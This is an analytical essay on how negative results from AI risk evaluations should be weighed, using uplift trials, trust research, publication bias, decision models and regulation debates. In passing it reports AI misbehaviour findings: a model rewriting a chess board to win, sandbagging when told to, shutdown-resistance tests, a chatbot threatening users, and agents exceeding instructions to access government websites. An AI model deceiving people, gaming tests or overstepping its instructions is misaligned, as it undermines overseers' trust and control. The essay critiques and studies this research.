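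On one question, the forecasters may even have given the result too much weight. When asked what share of people would succeed with models if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, half of them gave figures between 6% and 7.5%. The median for 2030 was only 11%. But with four successes among 77 people, the true rate for 2025 models could easily have been anywhere from about 2% to 13%, even before allowing for better models. The forecasters' earlier predictions had been too high, and they seem to have responded by moving their estimates very close to the observed rate.

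### Trust in reassuring news

Psychologists have studied reactions to good and bad news about older hazards for decades. They usually call bad news "negative", so a "negative result" in their papers is one that finds a danger. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, traced many conflicts over risk to distrust and argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. His evidence came from an experiment in which people rated how each of 45 statements about the running of a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. On average, the bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points and the good news raised it by 3.07.

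That experiment concerned the people in charge of a hazard, but scientific findings about a hazard seem to get a similar reception. One of the three studies in *Better Negative than Positive?* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2001) gave people invented research on whether a food colouring was harmful. They trusted research that indicated a health risk more than research that indicated little risk, whether or not the source was credible, so distrust of companies with something to sell can't be the whole explanation. In another study, confidence in a result rose with the size of the danger it indicated.

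A careless experiment can easily miss a real effect, so a reader who knows nothing else about two studies might reasonably trust the alarming one more than the one that found nothing. White, Pahl and colleagues (2003), in *Trust in Risky Messages*, tried to separate distrust of null findings from distrust of good news by varying both whether a message reported a definite or a null finding and whether the news was good or bad. The 235 participants still trusted the bad news more, but only those who already disliked food additives distrusted the good news. In a second experiment, with 252 people, the additive was a vitamin, which most people view favourably. Participants had more confidence in whichever message agreed with their existing attitude, and the reassuring messages changed their view of the risk more than the alarming ones did.

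Eiser and White describe a similar reversal. When people read about six good and six bad events in the nuclear industry, the bad events affected their trust more. When the same events were attributed to the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively, the good events affected their trust more. On this account, people give more weight to news that confirms what they already believe, and experiments on nuclear power and food colouring made this look like a general tendency to give more weight to bad news.

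Some studies still find that bad news has more effect than good news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear views interpreted events to fit those views, but bad events had more effect than good ones on people with intermediate views. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, ran an experimental survey of 393 student nurses and also found results consistent with Slovic's asymmetry. If AI is similar, a negative result will reassure people who already like the technology, have little effect on people who fear it, and move undecided people less than an equally strong finding of danger would. None of these experiments was about AI, and most measured trust in a message or a manager, which is only one step towards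 an estimate of risk.

A company that publishes every evaluation by rule may gain more trust than one that announces a single clean result. This is an inference from research that distinguishes general policies from single events (White and Eiser, 2005, *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*). According to Eiser and White, good policies at a nuclear plant raised trust by 3.64 points on Slovic's scale, while good events raised it by 2.50. A follow-up on a smaller scale found increases of 1.69 and 0.83.

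Openness also made a large difference. In a further experiment, people learned that plant managers had correctly detected a danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly judged that all was well, and that the managers had been either open or secretive about it. Openly admitting a false alarm raised trust more than openly reporting a real danger. Trust fell severely only when managers missed a danger and then concealed it, though it also fell when they kept a correct all-clear to themselves. This gives risk managers an incentive to err on the side of warning, since one needless warning does not harm their reputation. Eiser and White tested only single events, and they expect people to lose patience with somebody who repeatedly raises false alarms.

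In March 1991 the medical journal JAMA printed two studies of radiation and cancer back to back, one that found an effect and one that did not. Koren and a colleague searched databases covering 168 North American daily newspapers for the following week and found 19 reports. Nine covered only the study that found an effect, so their readers would not have learned from them that the null result existed. The other ten covered both studies, giving an average of 354 words to the one that found an effect and 192 to the one that did not. No report covered only the null result. This was a single pair of studies, and editors may have had other reasons to prefer one of them.

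### Replies to the uplift trials

Some critics said that novices were the wrong people to test in the Active Site trial, because experts should benefit from a better model sooner. By the time novices in a trial can build a virus, models may have been helping trained people for years. There is some historical support for this argument. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, had members with graduate degrees, and US investigators blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a government biodefence researcher.

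The main counterargument is that novices far outnumber experts. If one American in a million would kill on a vast scale given the means, there are about 300 such people in a population of 300 million, but on average only 0.2 among the 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. A willing expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a willing novice for the two groups to pose an equal risk. Experts may well have that advantage today, when almost no novice could succeed, but it would shrink quickly if models began to help novices.

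A critic can consistently dismiss a negative result from novices and still be alarmed by a positive one. Suppose that a trial of novices would find uplift from 20% of the models that seriously help experts and from 2% of those that do not. A positive result would then multiply the odds that a model seriously helps experts by ten, but a negative result would cut them by a factor of only about 1.2. This critic has to accept, though, that the trial was never likely to provide much evidence about experts, and should have thought so before seeing the results.

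This suggests that we can tell a fair criticism from a changed standard by asking whether anyone made it before the result came in. The concern about trained people predates Active Site's finding, since OpenAI's 2024 trial had already recruited 50 biologists with doctorates. It is a good objection to concluding from Active Site's trial that AI adds little biological risk, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that 2025 models gave beginners little help. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for known weapons refer to people with basic technical training, who are closer to Active Site's volunteers than to professional virologists.

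Critics have also pointed out that the volunteers could read online forums but not post questions on them, and that they earned an hourly wage, when a terrorist would be far more determined. If the trial had found a large uplift, critics could still have said that a motivated person would gain even more, so the objection about motivation implies that the trial understates the risk whatever the result. But somebody defending the models would then have pointed out that Active Site switched off the safety filters, which ordinary users can't do. To judge the size of the risk, critics have to consider the features of the trial that exaggerate it as well as those that hide it.

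Checking what people said about a study before its results came out is only a rough test, because people sometimes discover real flaws afterwards. Rodriguez and colleagues learned how much bad advice the models had given by reading the volunteers' conversations, which nobody could have done in advance. When an objection comes late, readers should also check whether the critic would apply it to a study with the opposite result. Someone who sets aside Active Site's main finding because only nine people finished should be equally wary of Anthropic's positive trials, in which about ten people had the model.

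Readers also disagreed about OpenAI's 2024 trial, in which the experts' gain of 0.88 points was not statistically significant. A reader could take the lack of significance as reassuring or the gain as worrying, but the trial was too small to support either conclusion. It is more useful to ask how large a gain would have mattered.

Statistical corrections for testing several outcomes at once add to such disputes, because they help a developer that hopes to find no uplift but hinder one that has to prove its model is below a threshold.

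### What safety researchers publish

Some biases blamed on audiences may begin earlier, when researchers choose what to study and report. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at UK AISI (2025), argues this about research on scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that people do not want it to have. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

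The researchers who studied language in apes were often devoted to their animals, collected impressive anecdotes and rarely asked what they would see by chance. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to show that apes could use language, recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers and analysed the signs statistically. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right answers. Nim's longest "sentence" was a 16-sign request for an orange. After Terrace published his negative result, funders abandoned the field.

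Summerfield and colleagues find similar habits in work on scheming. A researcher suggested that GPT-4 use the website TaskRabbit and browsed the site for it, but in the widely repeated version, GPT-4 decided to hire a TaskRabbit worker and lied to him about being blind. In a study of models that cheated at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might simply have been playing badly.

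Other studies lacked the comparison needed to support their conclusions. In a well-known paper on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models complied. This shows that models can underperform when told to, but gives no reason to think they would do so unprompted. Many experiments on resistance to being switched off gave a model two conflicting instructions and reported how often it followed the more worrying one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a harmless conflict, such as which dessert to recommend. If models are just as inconsistent about desserts, confusing instructions explain the original result.

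They also think the field invites motivated reasoning, because a small, close-knit group with strong views about the danger writes most of the papers. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they discuss had been formally peer reviewed. They acknowledge that researchers usually share their code and data and that some have begun to register their plans in advance. They conclude that the methods were too weak to support strong claims "either way", so their critique does not show that models do not scheme. Later events have made the danger harder to dismiss as a product of storytelling. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites, and no researcher had written a script to tempt them.

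Criticisms of studies that find misbehaviour can also weaken reassuring results. If an artificial scenario is a poor guide to how often models misbehave, good behaviour in that scenario is weak evidence too. METR raised this objection to Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. A study of misbehaviour needs a condition in which a well-behaved model would pass, and a study that finds no misbehaviour needs a positive control to show that its test could have detected it.

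Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, write that AI researchers seldom publish negative results because journals and conferences reject them, writing them up takes time and few people cite them. This is plausible, but they don't measure it, and they are discussing AI research as a whole, not risk evaluations in particular. As a warning, they cite a project that tried to repeat 193 experiments from influential cancer papers. The 50 it could repeat had effects 85% smaller on average than the originals.

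In a pilot study of ten papers on alignment and safety, Navaie judged that only one reported its results completely, though nine seriously discussed their limitations. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team exercise that had checked its main claim. He coded the papers alone, so nobody has tested whether another reader would agree. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is in progress.

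Navaie's count of zero in ten papers doesn't show that independent checking is uncommon, although he argues that it does because the upper end of the 95% interval is about 28%. A new paper can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to attempt, so his measure would miss most replications even in a field that did them routinely. A fairer count would look for later work that tested papers published several years ago. The finding on complete reporting has a similarly wide interval, from about 2% to 40%, but it bears more directly on negative results because an author can choose to include failures in the original paper.

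Neither paper shows which way publication bias tilts the evidence about AI risk. It could make the risk look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose that 20 teams independently test for a harmful tendency that does not exist, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. There is a 64% chance that at least one will report finding it. If only teams with positive results publish, readers will see the alarming result and none of the negative ones. But a team that invents a safety technique will also prefer to publish when the technique works, which makes the problem look easier to solve than it is. Developers also have commercial reasons to publish reassuring tests of their own models, and Anthropic's sabotage reports are lengthy published examples of negative findings about misalignment.

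The harm from selective publication depends on what a study claims. A single well-documented case can prove that a model is able to deceive someone, even if failed attempts elsewhere go unpublished. But those failures matter a great deal for estimating how often deception happens. Journalists and policymakers often read proof that a model can deceive as evidence of how often it does, even when the researchers have warned against it.

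### Treating missing evidence as reassurance

Some audiences give too little weight to tests that found nothing, while others are reassured even though nobody has run a good test. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines the second habit among opponents of regulation. In 2024, several members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose SB 1047, an AI safety bill. They argued that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

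Critics sometimes underrate the case for waiting to regulate. Rules can block useful research, favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and prove hard to repeal. As the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued, there are no past catastrophes from advanced AI against which to check estimates of their probability, so legislators have no good way to tell a careful estimate from a guess. A group of 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani took a moderate version of this position, writing that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. That leaves room for cheaper and more easily reversed ones, and the group also called for incident reporting, testing and a registry.

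Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable but say that the available evidence predictably leaves out certain risks. Some harms are much harder to study in a laboratory than others. Companies fund or carry out much of the research and decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Lawyers advise engineers not to put safety concerns in writing, because a court might later see them. When a company follows this advice, outsiders can infer almost nothing about its product from the lack of evidence of danger in its files.

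A record without disasters is also weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of destruction on every flight would survive nine of them 39% of the time. If AI had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, three years would pass without one about 94% of the time. Three such years would be some evidence of safety, but far too little to distinguish a harmless technology from one most people would consider intolerably dangerous.

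The historical part of the argument is less convincing. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation, and they invite readers to guess which of three quotations is about AI. The quotations do sound alike, but a demand for more evidence about smoking was unreasonable in 1965 because strong evidence already existed. The same demand may be fair where strong evidence is lacking. In *Smokescreen*, a popular account of the same dispute, Hiscott (2025) admits that the comparison is also limited because some heads of AI companies talk openly about their products' dangers. She adds that they may do so partly to persuade governments to rely on their advice.

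Both sides also accuse their opponents of having a stake in the debate. Casper and colleagues report that five of the 17 authors on Bommasani's article had ties to technology companies that the article did not disclose. Summerfield and colleagues say that safety researchers are prone to see what they fear. These charges might justify checking someone's work more carefully, but they don't show that a particular argument is wrong.

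It is more useful to ask people who want more evidence before regulating, like critics of the Active Site trial, to state in advance what evidence would be enough. If no finding would be enough, the call for evidence is a decision not to regulate. Bommasani's group proposed four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and research on how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology. Casper and colleagues reply that nobody could say when these had been reached, and that a published database of AI risks might already satisfy the first.

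Their own proposal separates two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and they accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents or let outsiders test their systems. They see ignorance as a reason to adopt these rules, because the rules produce the missing evidence. The food industry faces both kinds, in ingredient bans and nutrition label requirements. By their February 2025 count, which predates California's disclosure law, the EU fully met nine of 15 goals for process regulation, while the UK and the US met one each.

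Casper and colleagues say the cost of requiring companies to register large models is practically negligible. That is fair for a registration form but not for regular outside assessments, which require scarce experts and can delay a release. Still, the proposal should appeal both to people who doubt the dangers and to people who fear them. A company that had to report all its risk assessments would have to publish the ones that found nothing, with enough detail for outsiders to judge how thoroughly it had looked for danger.

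## What a possible negative result adds to the value of research

A simple decision model shows when a reassuring assessment leads to a better decision. Suppose a new AI system is dangerous with probability *p*. A dangerous system causes harm *H* unless its developer takes a precaution, which costs *C* and always works. Without an assessment, the developer should take the precaution if *C* is less than *pH*.

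The developer can also run the evaluation from the earlier statistical example, with a 10% chance of danger, a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Let *H* be 100. If the developer takes the precaution only after a positive result, it takes it 15% of the time and leaves a dangerous system unprotected 4% of the time, for an expected loss of 4 from missed dangers. Its total expected loss is 4 + 0.15*C*.

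| Cost of precaution | Best default | Loss without the test | Loss if only a positive result leads to precaution | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Precaution | 2 | 4.3 | None |
| 7 | Precaution | 7 | 5.05 | 1.95 |
| 20 | No precaution | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 50 | No precaution | 10 | 11.5 | None |

When the precaution costs 7, the developer would take it by default, so a positive result changes nothing. The whole gain comes from the negative result, which lets the developer skip the precaution, saving an expected 5.95 but adding 4 in expected harm. When the precaution costs 20, the developer would skip it by default, so the whole gain comes from the positive result. The test is worth most, 4.5, when the precaution costs 10 and the developer would otherwise be indifferent between taking it and skipping it.

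If the precaution carries a loss of 2, relaxing it after a negative result is a mistake, because the remaining 4.7% chance of danger is high enough to justify keeping it. With a better test, one with a sensitivity of 95%, relaxing the precaution after a negative result would cut the expected loss from 2 to 0.87.

Decision-makers don't always start from the better default. A government that does nothing about a danger, even though the precaution costs only 7, expects to lose 10. The test would cut that expected loss to 5.05, and all of the improvement would come from positive results. A regulator that insists on a precaution costing 20 could use the test to cut its expected loss from 20 to 7, entirely through negative results. Whether the test's value comes from positive or negative results depends on the default, even when that default is a poor choice.

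If each unit of loss is $1 million and the precaution costs $7 million, the test is worth $1.95 million, almost exactly what Active Site spent on its trial. A biological catastrophe would do far more than $100 million of damage, so the price of a trial is rarely a good reason not to run one.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal agent. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more of the evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces a closely related argument to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s but never published it.

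The proof compares choosing an act after seeing the result with choosing one beforehand:

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Sᵢ) P(Rₖ | Sᵢ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Sᵢ) P(Rₖ | Sᵢ) uᵢⱼ

Here Sᵢ is a possible state of the world, such as "the system is dangerous", Rₖ is a possible test result, and uᵢⱼ is the utility of act *j* in state *i*. On the left, the agent picks the best act for each result, while on the right it picks one act for all of them. An agent free to choose separately can still choose the same act every time, so it cannot do worse. It does better if no single act is best for every result.

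The numbers for a precaution costing 7 illustrate the proof. Each entry is the part of the expected loss that comes from cases with that result.

| Act | Negative result | Positive result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | 5.95 | 1.05 | 7 |
| No precaution | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Better act for each result | 4 | 1.05 | 5.05 |

The loss of 4.3 when the precaution costs 2 does not contradict the theorem. An ideal agent would keep the precaution at that cost after either result, so the test would not cause the agent a loss.

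Skyrms spells out the proof's assumptions. Running the test must not change the state of the world or the agent's options. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. As an example of a test that violates these assumptions, Skyrms cites an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it.

### How information can do harm

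A developer that overestimates its test's sensitivity may drop a precaution it should keep. If it believes the sensitivity is 95% when it is really 60%, it will think a negative result leaves a 0.6% chance of danger and will drop a precaution that costs 2. Its expected loss will then rise from 2 to 4.3. The same mistake does no harm when the precaution costs 7, because dropping it is right at either sensitivity. But if the true sensitivity were below about 39%, dropping even that precaution would be wrong. Developers may find it increasingly hard to tell whether their test's sensitivity is above such a threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

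Selective reporting can make even a well-understood test misleading. A developer could run the test three times and report only a clean run. If the runs are independent, a dangerous system will produce at least one clean run 78% of the time. A regulator that takes the report at face value and drops a precaution costing 7 will have an expected loss of 8, which is worse than if nobody had run the test.

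Hiding positive results altogether does less damage if the default is precaution, because the precaution stays in place when no result is reported. If the default is no precaution, hiding them makes the test worthless.

Outsiders cannot always judge what a report leaves out. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so the redactions are much less worrying than a hidden test result. But METR also said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who cannot see it cannot decide for themselves which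 one to accept.

People who respond to only one kind of result lose the value of the other. When the precaution costs 7, the test is worth nothing if people take the precaution even after a negative result. Repeated testing can even leave them worse off. Ten independent tests of a harmless system have a 65% chance of producing at least one false alarm. If people take a precaution costing 20 after any alarm and ignore the negative results, their expected loss is 13.7, compared with 10 with no testing.

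After one negative result, a developer facing a precaution cost of 7 could release the system immediately, with an expected loss of 4.7. Waiting for a second, independent test could reduce this to about 2.7, so it would be worthwhile if the delay added a loss of less than about 2. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up this opportunity because the release is irreversible, but one that can withdraw its model can keep testing after release.

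Whether a model can be withdrawn also affects which test result is valuable. If withdrawal would prevent half of the harm, the expected loss without a precaution falls from 10 to 5, so a precaution costing 7 is no longer the sensible default. The test is still worth 1.95, but all of that value now comes from the positive result. Negative results should therefore matter more for open-weight models such as gpt-oss, which can't be withdrawn once released.

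Rivals create a different problem because they may also respond to the information. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that Good's guarantee no longer holds in strategic settings, where an agent's actions can change the probabilities of the states it cares about. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), research on technology races has found that risk depends partly on what competitors know about one another's capabilities.

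*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they also took account of their opponent's earlier choices. If companies behave similarly, an announcement that a rival's model has dangerous new abilities could make companies that are behind cut corners, while a finding that it lacks them could reassure those companies that they are still close. A reassuring result about the model's behaviour might instead encourage them to cut corners, by making fast development look safe. The players were not running companies, so the experiment is better evidence that such reactions are possible than of how large they would be.

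### When the tester wants approval

Good's agent runs the test and makes the decision, and wants only to choose well. A developer that tests its own model usually also wants permission to sell it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this kind of conflict with a prosecutor who must report findings honestly but can choose how to investigate. The judge starts with a 30% estimate that the defendant is guilty and will convict if it reaches 50%. A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

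The same reasoning applies to a developer whose regulator requires a precaution costing 7 and will drop the requirement if the chance of danger is no more than 7%. The best test for the developer would clear every harmless system and 68% of the dangerous ones. It would clear 97% of systems overall, and after each clearance the regulator would estimate the chance of danger at exactly 7%. The regulator's expected loss would be 7, the same as with no test, so the developer would get all of the benefit.

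This test has a sensitivity of only 32%, but it never raises a false alarm. A developer that wants approval can therefore produce positive results that deserve complete trust, even though its negative results are almost no evidence of safety. This gives regulators a reason to treat a company's positive and negative results differently, provided that they would treat an independent tester's results more evenly.

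Kamenica and Gentzkow also find that a persuader cannot gain if the other party would already do what the persuader wants. If the precaution costs 20, the regulator already does not require it, so a test could only hurt the developer. A company that can already release its models freely has little commercial reason to look for danger, which may help explain why so few of the Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis reviewed came with safety results.

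These calculations assume that the tester reports honestly and that the regulator knows how the test works. Both assumptions are optimistic about current practice, since companies often don't disclose what score would have changed their minds.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, add the cost of research. In their model, a company pays for studies and always wants approval, while an evaluator wants to approve only good products. Approval is irreversible. They compare three arrangements:

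- The company decides when to stop its research, and makes a single request for approval.
- The evaluator can keep asking for more evidence.
- The evaluator commits in advance to the standard that the evidence must meet.

If research is free and nobody minds waiting, the company-controlled process approves too many harmful products, while an evaluator that commits to a standard makes no mistakes. This ranking largely reverses when research costs money and delays matter. A company facing a strict standard abandons its research too early, so some good products never win approval. The evaluator also tends to demand too much, because it does not count the company's profits. Leaving the company in control may then produce the best combined outcome for the company and the evaluator.

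This argument supports letting AI companies decide for themselves less than it might seem to. Even when the company controls the process, it has to persuade a separate evaluator before the product goes ahead, whereas under a voluntary safety framework the developer is both company and evaluator. A catastrophe could also harm people who never bought the product and whose governments had no say in its release. Their losses should be counted too, and the larger they are, the stronger the case for an outside evaluator with a high standard.

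Henry and Ottaviani find that the evaluator and the company always do better if the evaluator commits to a standard in advance than if it can keep asking for more evidence. An evaluator that commits has a reason to set a somewhat lower standard, because doing so encourages the company to do more research. An AI regulator that announced what evidence would justify lighter safeguards might therefore get better evidence than one that decided case by case.

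Legislation could create such an evaluator. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Rules like these would move the default towards precaution. If a negative result could then lift a restriction, such results would become more valuable, and developers would have more reason to design tests that produce them.

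### Tests for tomorrow's dangers

Luca Righetti has argued since 2024 that researchers should spend less time proving that current systems are safe and more time working out how to tell whether future ones are dangerous. He repeated this advice in his essay for METR after the Active Site trial. Most tests, he argued, such as biology quizzes, can rule out danger but cannot confirm it. By the time a model is dangerous, nobody may have a test convincing enough to justify an expensive response.

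In the decision model, an easy quiz is a test with high sensitivity and many false alarms. Suppose 95% of dangerous systems pass the quiz, and so do half of the harmless ones. If a system fails, its chance of being dangerous falls from 10% to about 1%, and this possibility makes the quiz worth 2.7 to a developer who would otherwise take a precaution costing 7. If the system passes, the chance rises only to 17%, which is too low to justify a precaution costing 20, so the quiz is worthless for that decision.

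Righetti is therefore right about costly measures that nobody will take without strong evidence, such as pausing development. The tests he wants take a long time to design, so researchers have to start before they expect a positive result. Bova and colleagues simulated dangerous-capability testing and reached a compatible conclusion. They recommend dividing investment between tests close to the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

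His advice is less convincing when a developer would take a less burdensome precaution by default. In that case, a test that can only clear systems may be what the developer needs, as Anthropic's automated tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 were.

A study designed to detect danger can also be valuable when it finds none. According to Righetti, Active Site's trial helped to establish how well novices do without AI. If a later trial finds that AI raises their success rate by, for example, 15 percentage points, the earlier negative result will make that increase easier to interpret. A model with only one decision leaves out this benefit.

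### Whether reassurance raises risk

Some people worry that successful safety work could make AI more dangerous. Wei Dai's November 2025 essay *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* divides problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can recognise them. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a problem they understand remains unsolved, so solving it brings deployment forward and leaves less time to deal with the problems they don't understand. Dai concludes that work on well-understood problems may have little value or even do harm, and that making the obscure ones understandable is more important.

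*Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering what happens inside AI models, includes a similar risk in a checklist of the work's possible side effects. The concern is that people may worry less about deceptive models, which could encourage companies or countries to race harder.

Dai's argument also applies to negative results, because a negative result can remove the only concern holding a system back. The precaution, which carries a loss of 7, might be a delay that would also prevent a second, equally harmful danger that the test cannot detect. Relaxing after a negative result lowers the expected loss by 1.95 if only the first danger is counted, but it exposes people to the second danger 85% of the time. Relaxing does more harm than good if the second danger has a probability above about 2.3%. At 5%, the expected loss would rise from 7 to 9.3.

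An ideal agent that knew about the second danger would keep the delay. Dai is concerned about leaders who don't know about it, and for them the negative result would be harmful. The argument is much weaker when the precaution guards against one specific danger. For example, removing a filter that blocks questions about viruses does not expose anyone to a model with hidden goals. Whether a reassuring result raises risk therefore depends largely on how many other dangers the same precaution was preventing.

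One commenter on the essay was suspicious of any argument that a straightforward improvement is bad because people will respond to it badly. That suspicion is a reasonable starting point, but people do sometimes respond badly. Dai also considers a reply, attributed to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that solving a well-understood problem may be a necessary step towards solving an obscure one. Testing today's models could similarly teach researchers how to find subtler dangers later, but not if the tests only confirmed what everybody expected.

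The research group Modeling Cooperation has published an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and colleagues that helps estimate how large the effect could be. Companies in the model trade safety against performance. When a breakthrough makes systems safer, companies use some of the gain to build riskier but more capable ones, and competition can cancel the improvement entirely. A breakthrough can increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. If companies care so little about safety that they are already pushing performance as far as they can, they have no room to take more risk, and any safety improvement helps.

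A negative result is worse than a breakthrough in one respect, because it does not make the system safer. If the result is correct, the company was paying to prevent a danger that did not exist. If it is wrong, the company takes more risk without any safety improvement to offset it.

### Savings and trust

A negative result can be useful because it lets people avoid the cost of needless precautions. When the precaution costs 7, skipping it after a negative result from the original test saves more than it adds in expected harm, so ignoring the result would also be a mistake.

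Credible reassurance might also make decision-makers more likely to heed later warnings. For a precaution costing 20, a test that would be worth 3 if they heeded every warning would be worth 1.5 if they heeded only half. If the tester's record of reporting negative results candidly raised that share to 80%, the test would be worth 2.4. The earlier negative results would then have added 0.9, even if none had changed a decision when it came out. The experiments on openness at nuclear plants make this plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI.

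Reassurance that turns out to be wrong can also damage trust, so a tester that hopes to earn trust by reassuring people should first improve the sensitivity of its tests.

### When only a few years remain

Evaluations compete for money and people with research that reduces risk directly, such as work on safeguards or training methods. Which is the better use of those resources depends on how soon the danger might arrive, and some forecasters have recently begun to expect it much sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that he had shifted strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research entirely, and soon, because AI was already much better at that work than he had realised and was improving faster.

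Negative results go out of date sooner when AI models improve quickly. Kinniment and colleagues measured the length of tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and found that the length models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would more than triple in six months, the time between the last session of Active Site's trial and the publication of its results.

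A research team also loses more by waiting for an answer when the deadline is short. Suppose the team can work on either of two dangers, A with a probability of 10% and B with a probability of 8%. Either would cause a harm of 100, and the team could halve the harm from one of them by spending all the remaining time on it. By default it works on A, which prevents an expected loss of 5. A second group of the same size could test for A with the original evaluation. The team would switch to B if the result were negative, because A would then be less likely than B, and would keep working on A if it were positive.

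An instant answer would be worth 1.4, all of it from the negative result. If the test took eight months, about as long as Active Site's trial took from first session to publication, it would be worth about 1.1 with three years left and 0.5 with one. But the testers could have spent those eight months working on a third danger as serious as B. That work would have prevented an expected loss of 0.9 with three years left, slightly less than the value of the test, and 2.7 with one year left, more than five times the test's value.

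These numbers are only illustrative, and they favour direct research by assuming that the testers would be equally good at it. They also depend on having a close alternative. If B had a probability of 4%, the team would stay with A even after a negative result, so the test would have no value. Under a short deadline, quick automated tests are much easier to justify than another eight-month trial, provided their sensitivity has already been established.

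In this example, the negative result reduces risk because the team moves to a more serious danger. A developer that drops a precaution may not do anything similar. If the precaution costs 7, the developer saves an expected 5.95 but adds 4 in expected harm. For someone who cares only about preventing catastrophes, this is a loss unless each unit saved prevents at least 0.67 units of harm elsewhere. A funder can make that happen by moving a grant to a different danger. A company that saves money on safeguards can spend it on better security, but it can equally well spend it on training a more powerful model.
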